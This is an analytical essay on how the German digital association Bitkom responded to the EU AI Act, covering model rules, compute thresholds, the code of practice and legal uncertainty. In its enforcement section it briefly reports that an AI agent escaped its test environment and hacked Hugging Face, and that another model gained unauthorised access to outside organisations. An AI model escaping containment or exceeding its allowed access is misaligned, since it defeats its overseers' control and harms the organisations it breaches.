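# Bitkom's reaction to the EU AI Act, from the December 2023 deal to its entry into force in August 2024

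## Bitkom, the AI Act and the deal of December 2023

Bitkom (2023), the main trade association of Germany's digital economy, called the agreement of 9 December 2023 on the EU's AI Act a "political showcase success" at the expense of business and society. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, said the compromise went too far in regulating generative AI, which produces text and images, and hampered companies.

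Bitkom (2023) called the deal on the AI Act a *Schaufenster-Erfolg*, German for "shop-window success". The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024). The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the text in a trilogue and reached a political compromise on the night of 8 December 2023. When Rohleder judged the deal, officials had yet to turn it into a finished legal text, and the formal votes were still ahead.

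### Whom Bitkom speaks for

In a position paper of October 2023, Bitkom (2023) counted more than 2,200 member companies, with a yearly turnover of 200 billion euros in Germany and more than two million employees. About 1,000 of the members are small and medium-sized businesses and over 500 are start-ups. Bitkom says its members also include "almost all global players". Of the members, 82 percent have their headquarters in Germany, 8 percent elsewhere in the EU, 7 percent in the United States and 3 percent in the rest of the world.

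Those percentages count companies, so a start-up with ten employees weighs as much in them as a cloud corporation. Seven percent of 2,200 is roughly 150 American firms, and if almost all global players belong, the largest developers of AI models are presumably among them. Most of the German members are probably in a different position: if they use AI at all, they buy access to somebody else's model and build on it. (In March 2024 Bitkom (2024) put the share of German companies using AI at 13 percent.)

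Both groups want a law that is clear and cheap to follow, but they may disagree about who should carry the duties. A rule that binds the developer of a model costs the developer money and may spare its customers some work. Without such a rule, the customers are responsible for a product whose core they did not build. Traces of both interests appear in Bitkom's longest paper on the negotiations, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (July 2023). There Bitkom objected to "far-reaching obligations" on model developers and, a paragraph later, warned against shifting the burden to companies that use a system but lack the data and know-how to meet it. Bitkom's statements are best read as what such a membership could agree to say in public, and outsiders cannot tell from them which members pressed for what.

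Two people besides Rohleder spoke for Bitkom on the Act in these months: Ralf Wintergerst, its president, and Susanne Dehmel, a member of its executive board. Wintergerst was still president in July 2026, when he commented on the next set of rules in Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026).

### How the Act works

The Act mostly classifies AI by how people use it, and it bans a few uses outright. These include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal.

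High-risk systems are legal but carry the strictest requirements, including risk management, control of data quality and technical documentation. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that an outside body has to check before sale, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list that covers hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and several other fields. Some systems, high-risk or not, have transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-generated content.

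*Final Approval and Publication of the AI Act* (Pingen, 2024) lists the separate chapter on general-purpose AI models alongside the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency rules. Such models can do many different tasks and go into many different products. In 2023 most people called them foundation models, and the usual example was GPT-4, on which OpenAI had built ChatGPT. *Explore the EU AI Act* shows that the chapter has six articles in four sections. They determine which models pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk tied to the capabilities of the most powerful models; what every provider must do; what providers of systemic-risk models must do in addition; and how codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties, are drawn up. These duties apply to the model itself, regardless of its later use, and Bitkom objected to that more than to anything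 else in the deal.

For high-risk systems, the Act uses the New Legislative Framework, a method the EU has long applied to machinery and other industrial goods. The framework consists of two legal acts from 2008 and one from 2019. According to the European Commission, one of them is effectively a template for future product laws. The legislator writes only the essential requirements into the law, for instance that a machine must not injure its operator. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies for technical solutions, and they draw up a standard or pick an existing one. It becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities take the product to meet the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. CEN's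 *The 'New Approach'* explains that using the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer who chooses another technical solution has to demonstrate that it satisfies the law.

In *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), Bitkom called this arrangement a model of success, in which the legislator defines the goals of protection and industry makes them concrete through standards. In a later paper on the framework, Bitkom named that division of work as one of two core principles to preserve. The other is a graded system of conformity checks, which in its lightest form lets a manufacturer do the check in-house. The division of work appeals to companies because they help write the standards, which gives them a say in what the law requires in practice, and because a standard can change without new legislation. No harmonised standards for general-purpose models existed in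 December 2023, and the negotiators agreed that providers of systemic-risk models could rely on codes of practice until some did.

### How models became the last dispute

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI by name. One recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with companies further down the supply chain. In late 2022 the Council went further and proposed extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways, while exempting providers that excluded all such uses in their instructions. The Commission would decide later how far the requirements applied to these systems.

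By then ChatGPT had appeared, and Euractiv (2023) wrote that its rise disrupted the negotiations. In June 2023 Parliament proposed placing duties directly on the developers of foundation models. They would have had to reduce risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy, test their models throughout the life cycle, register them in an EU database and, for generative AI, publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

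Spain held the Council presidency that autumn and tried to bring the two sides together. According to Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2023), Spain's October proposal had two tiers. All providers of foundation models would disclose information about their models and respect EU copyright law. Independent auditors would also regularly check "very capable" models, which officials would identify by computing power or the amount of training data. The talks stalled on 10 November because France, supported by Germany and Italy, refused binding rules for foundation models.

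Eight days later the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a non-paper, an informal document for discussion, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology, so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems with specific uses and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They rejected the two tiers. The mandatory part was the model card, a data sheet that every developer would publish, including the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body "could" check how developers applied the cards. Sanctions would not apply at first. The EU might set up penalties, after a further impact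 assessment, only if developers repeatedly broke the code during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches.

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defended the plan as a condition for playing "in the top AI league worldwide", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology. The plan met hostility in Parliament, where one official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said on 15 November that he did not want the matter moved out of the legal text, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports.

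Jascha Bareis made the sharpest criticism in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He attributed the governments' position to pressure from the European model developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and argued that it would move compliance costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies downstream. He also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. This somewhat overstated the case, since the non-paper did provide for a supervisory body and possible later sanctions. But every provision that could have compelled compliance was optional or postponed, and a developer who ignored the code in the first years would have risked little beyond bad publicity.

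The Commission had put forward its own compromise by 30 November, according to a statement on the dispute by the German AI Association (2023). The final round of the trilogue began on 6 December. Its result looks much more like the Spanish proposal than like the non-paper, with binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The deal kept codes as an aid to compliance.

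### What Bitkom had asked for

Bitkom's position changed several times in the five months before the deal. In July 2023 the association would have preferred no explicit rules for foundation models. If there had to be rules, it proposed to strike most of Parliament's list, including the duties to monitor risks and mitigate bias, but retain the requirements for technical documentation, instructions for use and a quality management system. Developers of these models would still have had modest legal duties.

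Bitkom went further in its October paper. It rejected Parliament's approach altogether and asked the negotiators to regulate only general-purpose AI in the sense of "a directly usable AI application". The rules would then cover a company that offered a finished translation program to the public, but not one that only trained the language model inside it. Bitkom wanted light duties even for finished applications, mainly to pass documentation and instructions along the value chain. It wanted still fewer obligations for open-source providers, and it wanted copyright, energy use and data protection kept out of the Act. Bitkom welcomed a statement by the German government and a paper by France and four smaller member states because both were meant to take foundation models out of the law.

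In a joint letter the same month, *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023), Bitkom and Numeum took much the same position on behalf of the German and French digital industries. Dehmel and her counterpart at Numeum rejected requirements for foundation models "per se". They also wrote of keeping "only higher-risk models in scope", which is hard to reconcile with that rejection and may simply be loose wording.

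Bitkom then shifted its position along with the governments. On 23 November, Rohleder and 32 other industry representatives signed *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by DigitalEurope, the sector's European umbrella organisation. It supported the member states that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. On 5 December, the day before the last round of negotiations, Wintergerst went further in Bitkom's *Europe on the brink of setting a decisive course for artificial intelligence* (2023). He backed the proposal of Germany, France and Italy for binding self-regulation, in which model developers help to draw up the requirements that then bind them. He insisted that this did not mean an absence of rules, since the requirements could be "very specific" and cover technical documentation, ethical principles or safety standards.

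In October Bitkom had wanted no requirements for foundation models as such. By 5 December it had accepted binding requirements for them, and the remaining dispute was over where to set them out and who should write them. The most likely reason for the shift is tactical. Parliament insisted on rules for models and Berlin had settled on self-regulation, so a demand for no requirements had no backers left.

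Wintergerst's version was also somewhat broader than the governments'. He included research institutions and civil society among those who would draw up the requirements, while the non-paper relied on best practices "within the developers community". He did not mention that there would initially be no sanctions, and so left open what would make the self-regulation binding.

When Rohleder attacked the deal four days later, he complained that codes of practice would cover only a small part of the requirements, while the law itself fixed the rest. He called the codes themselves a proven and welcome instrument.

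### From the deal to entry into force

German approval was in doubt for some weeks. On 26 January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI Association, noted the debate about the government's vote "with some astonishment". It criticised parts of the text, notably the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure so close to the European elections might do greater damage. Four days later Bitkom (2024) reported that the government had agreed on its position and would probably consent. The member states' permanent representatives approved the text on 2 February, although Italy and Austria had voiced misgivings, according to Agence Europe.

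Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament agrees AI Act*, 2024). The Council gave its final approval on 21 May. Wintergerst pointed out that day in Bitkom's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024) that the Act is directly applicable law in Germany. Both institutions signed it on 13 June (European Sources Online). It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August. Bitkom (2024) marked its entry into force with a last statement on 31 July.

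The Act's rules take effect in stages after its entry into force. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were to follow on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

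Bitkom's seven statements between the eve of the last trilogue round and the eve of entry into force followed these steps closely.

| Date | Speaker | Legislative step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | Ralf Wintergerst, president | Final round of the trilogue, due the next day |
| 9 December 2023 | Bernhard Rohleder, chief executive | Political agreement in the trilogue |
| 30 January 2024 | Ralf Wintergerst | German government's agreement on its position |
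| 2 February 2024 | Susanne Dehmel, member of the executive board | Vote of the member states' permanent representatives |
| 13 March 2024 | Ralf Wintergerst | Plenary vote in the European Parliament |
| 21 May 2024 | Ralf Wintergerst | Final adoption by the Council |
| 31 July 2024 | Ralf Wintergerst | Entry into force, due the next day |

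## Objections to the rules for general-purpose models and systemic risk

In Bitkom's statement of 9 December 2023, Rohleder complained that the EU would regulate general-purpose models "as technology in itself", regardless of their use. That accurately describes Articles 51 to 56 of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) similarly describes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the articles require of providers, and their strictest requirements apply to very few companies.

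### Duties for every model and for the most capable

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

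The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source providers from the two kinds of documentation if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its usage, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Bitkom had asked for copyright to stay out of the Act and for lighter duties on open-source providers, and it got the lighter duties. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 53 does not require providers to assess what harm their models might do.

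That obligation applies to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

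A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. A thousand chips, each completing a million billion per second, would take about 116 days to perform 10^25. Developers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and twice the data would put it well above. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), put the cost of training at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies developing systemic-risk models.

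*Recital 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes computing power as only "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities, and counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model qualifies, or once it becomes clear that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model itself, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

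The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model has to:

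- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Providers in both tiers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all model providers to help draw up the codes, with support from civil society, industry and academia. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU, and it could have written common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

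### Risks of the model and risks of its use

Bitkom's case against these rules starts from the premise that risks "materialize" in concrete applications, as it wrote in its October 2023 paper. The paper also said that developers can adapt an abstract model to many unpredictable applications. On 5 December, in Bitkom's statement before the last trilogue round, Wintergerst argued that providers cannot assess or reduce the risks effectively because they cannot anticipate how their models will be used. If these premises hold, a duty on the model's provider creates paperwork but does little to improve safety.

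A footnote to the October paper illustrates the point with a company that uses one foundation model to build both a skin-cancer detection system and a system for handling job applications. Skin colour strongly affects the risk of skin cancer, so the detection system has to take it into account, while the hiring system must ignore it. If the law obliges the developer of the underlying model to remove bias before either product exists, the developer does not know which risk assessment to make, because the two uses call for opposite ones. Making the model insensitive to skin colour worsens the detection system, which may then miss tumours, but leaving the sensitivity in may cause the hiring system to discriminate.

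This is a good argument against the proposal Bitkom was answering, in which Parliament put such duties on every developer of a foundation model. Under the adopted Act, however, both finished products would normally count as high-risk systems, so the company that builds each system must assess the risks of that use. The model's developer must give that company information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which could include how well it handles images of dark skin.

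Some of the difficulty remains for models above the threshold, because the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The provider of a very capable model may have to ask whether the model would spread discrimination through thousands of hiring tools, and Bitkom's footnote shows why that is hard to know in advance.

Other dangers depend much less on how a model is used. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software can do so for a bank's security team or a thief, and its developer can test for this ability without knowing who the customers will be. A firm that adds the model to a customer-service program is badly placed to run that test, because it can usually access the model only through an interface and has no commercial reason to check whether its chatbot could help somebody make a nerve agent. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but they need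 the developer's cooperation to do it before release, and only the developer can decide not to release the model.

The legislators based the upper tier on this reasoning, writing in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". They also conceded that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, when companies start working with it, which is a weaker version of Bitkom's point about unforeseeable uses. The European Commission also justifies rules at model level by arguing that providers need to understand their models well because other companies build them into products. Bareis's warning about downstream compliance costs was the same argument in economic terms.

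In October 2023, Bitkom asked that each requirement fall on whoever is "best suited to control the risks", which is a fair test of its own premise. For discrimination in hiring, that is mostly the company that makes or uses the hiring tool, but for help with weapons or cyberattacks, it is the model's developer. Bitkom's premise therefore holds for hiring discrimination but not for help with weapons or cyberattacks, which is closer to what the Act means by systemic risk.

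### How rigid the rules are

Bitkom's other main objection was that technology would change faster than the law. Wintergerst warned that rigid rules in the Act "would quickly become obsolete". Rohleder had the same worry when he complained that codes of practice would cover too little, and he cited the negotiations over the Act as a sign of how hard later changes would be.

The claim about codes does not fit the final text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the codes should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which contain nearly everything a provider has to do. Rohleder may have had better grounds on the morning after the deal, since the negotiators had then agreed on codes as an aid for systemic-risk models. He was also right in the sense that a code cannot waive a duty. But the duties are short and general. Article 55 requires tests "reflecting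 the state of the art" and names none, so the required testing can change with the field without a change in the law. That is close to the division of work between legislator and industry that Bitkom praises in product law. One difference is that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

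Bitkom's warning is more persuasive when applied to the compute threshold, the only specific number in these articles. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that alters details of a law without a new trilogue and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can update the documentation requirements and the criteria for designating models in the same way. Yet the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, even though legislators had just amended other parts of the Act.

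A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed it, including some that are far behind the most advanced models the definition refers to. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation and stay below it. Under the Act, a provider can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but both remedies require a decision on each model. Nobody has changed the threshold so far, although the legislators made it easy to change.

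On 2 February 2024 Bitkom also complained that the Act had failed to connect with international self-regulation such as the G7's code of conduct, voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced AI systems that the G7 governments published in October 2023. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it promotes codes of practice. But it does not mention the G7, and following the G7 code does not in itself make a company compliant with EU law, so Bitkom could fairly call the link weak. Under the G7 code, developers should identify and reduce risks before they release a system, using methods such as red-teaming. This is awkward for Bitkom, because if providers cannot assess a model without knowing its uses, they cannot follow this part of the G7 code either.

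### Bitkom's detailed proposals of June 2025

In its press statements from 2023 and 2024, Bitkom attacks rules for models in general but does not discuss the systemic-risk tier or its threshold. This is a considerable gap, because the claim that providers cannot assess risks matters mainly for that tier. Article 53 does not require such an assessment for models below it. Rohleder spoke before the text was finished, which excuses the omission in his remarks but not in the later statements.

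Bitkom published its detailed criticism in June 2025 in *AI Act Simplification*, a set of recommendations for revising the Act. It proposed that the EU should, in the long term, complement or replace the compute threshold with a direct assessment of dangerous capabilities, such as offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was a large change from 2023, because Bitkom now wanted models to be classified by what they could do, before anyone had settled on a use. Bitkom said the science of evaluation would first have to mature and produce reliable benchmarks that do not saturate quickly, meaning that models do not soon all score near the maximum. Article 51 already lets the Commission add benchmarks to the threshold.

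In the meantime, Bitkom wanted the systemic-risk thresholds reviewed every six months, and the values that determine whether a model counts as general-purpose reviewed at least once a year. The Act sets no such schedule and requires the Commission to act "when necessary". Bitkom's proposal looks sensible given what has happened to the 10^25 threshold since.

Companies that adapt somebody else's model had the more immediate worry that they might become providers themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Obligations on GPAI providers*, thought this likely for anyone who fine-tunes an existing model into a new general-purpose one. Bitkom asked the legislators to limit provider status to cases where a substantial modification results in a new model with general-purpose capabilities. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company generally becomes a new provider only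 if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most developers can therefore build on existing models without excessive burden. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and Bitkom had wanted the clarification in the law itself.

Bitkom's remaining request was a grace period beyond 2 August 2025 for companies that signed the code of practice. The code was due on 2 May, three months before the duties began, and it was late. The duties began on schedule, but the Commission could not enforce them against any provider for another year.

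### The code of practice

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it with suggestions from more than 1,000 stakeholders. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright help providers comply with Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security is for the small group subject to Article 55. The code is voluntary. The 21 companies that have signed all of it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two developers Bareis had blamed for the governments' resistance. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove another way that it complies on transparency and copyright.

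In Bitkom's *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), Dehmel gave the code a mixed review. Bitkom found the code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the law. It also welcomed the decision to specify safety outcomes and let providers choose the methods, which it thought better suited to a fast-moving technology. This approval is hard to reconcile with the charge of rigidity from 2023.

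Bitkom objected mainly to "open-ended risk identification", which it described as requiring companies with very capable models to search continuously for any conceivable risk the models could cause. Dehmel said this requirement would create new legal uncertainty, together with vaguely defined risks to society and fundamental rights for which hardly any established methods exist. Bitkom also criticised new paperwork, such as documenting complaints from copyright holders.

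She had a point about methods, since a company can hardly prove that it has searched well enough if nobody agrees on how to search. But the need for an open-ended search also follows from what Bitkom had been saying since 2023. If a model's uses are unforeseeable, any fixed list of risks will be incomplete and will become outdated. Bitkom wanted the rules to adapt to the technology, but it also wanted companies to know the requirements in advance, and these two goals conflict for the newest models.

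Later work supports the complaint about vagueness, at least for one part of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code, is a report on how to interpret a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It concentrates on a measure that requires providers to allocate four roles, from risk oversight to risk assurance, because that measure most needs clarification.

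### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on a model and believe its provider has fallen short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Many Bitkom members buy access to models and could use this channel.

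The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October it emerged that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

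The OpenAI incident is hard to reconcile with the premise that risk arises in use, because the agent broke out of a test when no customer had chosen an application for it. Bitkom could reply that a test is also a use, but then only the developer can control that use.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Those who think it does can cite Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's development, while those who disagree can cite the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

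## Warnings of legal uncertainty

When Rohleder attacked the deal on 9 December 2023, he also said that companies needed "swift legal certainty" (Bitkom's English version). A company has legal certainty when it knows in advance which rules apply to it, what they require and who enforces them. Bitkom repeated this demand throughout 2024, but used the term for four different problems.

One of Bitkom's warnings was that the Act left many decisive questions unanswered. Wintergerst said this in a statement on 13 March 2024 but did not list the questions (Bitkom, 2024). Bitkom repeated the complaint when the Act entered into force, Table.Media (2024) reported. Two years later, according to Bitkom, Wintergerst still saw too many open questions for companies to apply the new transparency rules with confidence.

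On 2 February 2024, Bitkom also raised the concern that authorities in the 27 member states would interpret the same text differently. In the same statement, Dehmel said that parts of the Act duplicate or even contradict existing law, naming the rules for medical devices and machinery. Nobody knew which German authorities would be responsible either. On 21 May, Bitkom listed among the pressing questions whether Germany would have a central supervisory authority, and what staff and funding it would have.

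These problems have different remedies. Guidelines, standards and court rulings can clarify a vague term over time, but if two EU laws really contradict each other, the EU legislators may have to change one of them. Naming the German authorities was the German government's job, so Bitkom's complaints about the AI Act were partly about its own government.

### Overlap with medical-device law

The best-documented overlap concerns medical devices. Many devices that use AI count as high-risk under the AI Act because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, to check them before sale.

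In June 2024 Bitkom sent three federal ministries papers on how the AI Act interacts with medical device law, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Anpassung KI-Verordnung im Zusammenspiel mit dem Medizinprodukterecht* (2024). An annex, *Anhang I*, contains the concrete cases. The same annex accompanies SPECTARIS's *Gemeinsame Position der Verbände der medizintechnischen Industrie in Deutschland zur KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)*, a joint letter from Germany's medical-technology associations, so the cases are not Bitkom's alone.

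One example is an app for mild sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The app uses AI to recognise sleep phases from the user's sounds and plays short noises to prevent unfavourable phases or positions. According to the associations, it carries little or no medical risk, but Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which sorts software into risk classes, places it in class IIa because of software risks such as data security. Class IIa requires a notified body, which the AI Act treats as a sign of significant danger. The app therefore becomes a high-risk AI system, and the same software risk is counted twice.

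This is a convincing example of bad coordination, since the AI Act relies on a classification created for the purposes of another law. But the manufacturer does not necessarily have to do everything twice. The associations themselves point out that Article 43 of the AI Act provides for a single procedure in which one body checks both sets of requirements. They also write that the risk management already required for medical devices covers almost everything required under the AI Act's risk management rules. They worry more about capacity. When the current device rules replaced the old ones, there were too few notified bodies, and the EU had to extend the deadlines.

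Outright contradictions are harder to find. The associations' strongest example concerns human oversight. The AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a stop button, but a sudden human intervention while a robot is operating on an eye could injure the patient. The Act lets providers adapt oversight to the risk and the context, but the associations could not tell whether a provider may leave out the button altogether. This leaves a question unanswered, though it may not be a contradiction.

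Another case concerns the term "safety component". A surgical robot might contain a speech-recognition tool that only documents the steps of an operation. If the tool failed, the operation could take longer, which could endanger the patient. Under a broad reading of the definition, the tool would therefore count as a safety component, as would nearly any AI built into a medical device. The associations wanted the term limited to systems that directly protect health.

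Dehmel was right that the laws fit together badly, but in a few of the conflicts the AI Act is the more permissive law. It lets manufacturers of systems that keep learning after sale have planned changes approved in advance, which the associations consider difficult under medical-device law. It also favours digital instructions for use, while the device rules do not let many products come with electronic instructions alone.

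By April 2026 the Commission had proposed applying the Act's high-risk requirements to medical devices through device law rather than directly. In *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), Bitkom supported this but warned that a device could still count as high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive uses. It considered the entry on access to public services, including healthcare, so broad that hospitals could not be sure whether software for allocating beds was high-risk.

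### The comparison with the GDPR

Bitkom's example of what could go wrong was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. Rohleder brought it up the day after the deal, and Dehmel and Wintergerst warned in early 2024 against repeating its mistakes. They said little about what those mistakes were, but Bitkom had described them on several anniversaries of the law.

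Achim Berg, Bitkom's president at the time, concluded that the GDPR had missed its most important goal, a uniform legal framework and practice across Europe (Bitkom, 2021). He blamed the many clauses that allow national exceptions and the slow coordination among 27 supervisory authorities. Germany had made matters worse with 18 authorities of its own, which often interpreted the law differently. According to Bitkom (2025), each federal state has an independent data protection authority, and there is a separate one at national level. Bavaria has two, which brings the total to 18. A software company with customers in several states can therefore get several opinions on the same article. In one of Bitkom's surveys, companies that were behind with the GDPR mainly blamed legal uncertainty and contradictory interpretations, both within Europe and between German states.

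Berg also complained that Germany read the GDPR too strictly. He said in a statement by Bitkom (2022) that the "German reading" needed an update. On the law's fifth anniversary, he added that Germany hardly used the room the law leaves for processing data, according to Bitkom. These complaints are the background to Dehmel's demand in February 2024 that Germany not again push its powers of market intervention "to the limits of what is permissible".

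Only Bitkom's complaint about 18 authorities concerns legal certainty. One strict authority can be more predictable than 18 lenient ones that disagree. When Bitkom warned of a repeat of the GDPR, it demanded both consistent and mild rules, but a government could meet either demand without the other.

Germany's data protection authorities saw the GDPR quite differently. In *5 Jahre Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2023), their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, called the law proven, workable and internationally recognised. The authorities enforce the law themselves, so their verdict is hardly neutral. But companies were also less negative than Bitkom's slogans suggest. In Bitkom's *5 years GDPR receives grade sufficient*, 45 percent said that the GDPR had made competitive conditions in the EU more uniform, and 51 percent that it had strengthened trust in digital processes, though half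 reported higher costs.

### The fear of 27 regimes

Start-ups and smaller companies would face "almost insurmountable problems" if they had to adapt their products to "27 different AI regulations", according to Bitkom's *Implementation of the AI Act determines Europe's chances with AI* (2024). There cannot literally be 27 regulations, because the Act is an EU regulation that applies directly, as Wintergerst himself said of Germany in May 2024, and national parliaments do not rewrite its requirements. Member states could still interpret those requirements differently, however. The GDPR also applies directly, and that did not prevent the differences Berg complained about.

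Member states are unlikely to interpret the rules for general-purpose models differently, because the Commission enforces those rules for the whole EU through its AI Office. Wintergerst assumed this central role in March 2024, when he asked the AI Office to keep the requirements for models practical. The fear therefore mainly concerns AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a diagnostic program, which national authorities mostly supervise. It matters more to the many German companies in Bitkom that build or use such systems than to the large model developers among its members.

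For these systems, the fear had some basis. In *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024), written for a Bundestag hearing on 15 May 2024, the Commission confirmed that the Act generally leaves member states free to organise their supervision. The Bundestag's digital committee evidently saw the problem too, since it had asked how Germany could give companies a single point of contact when responsibilities were divided by sector and by federal state.

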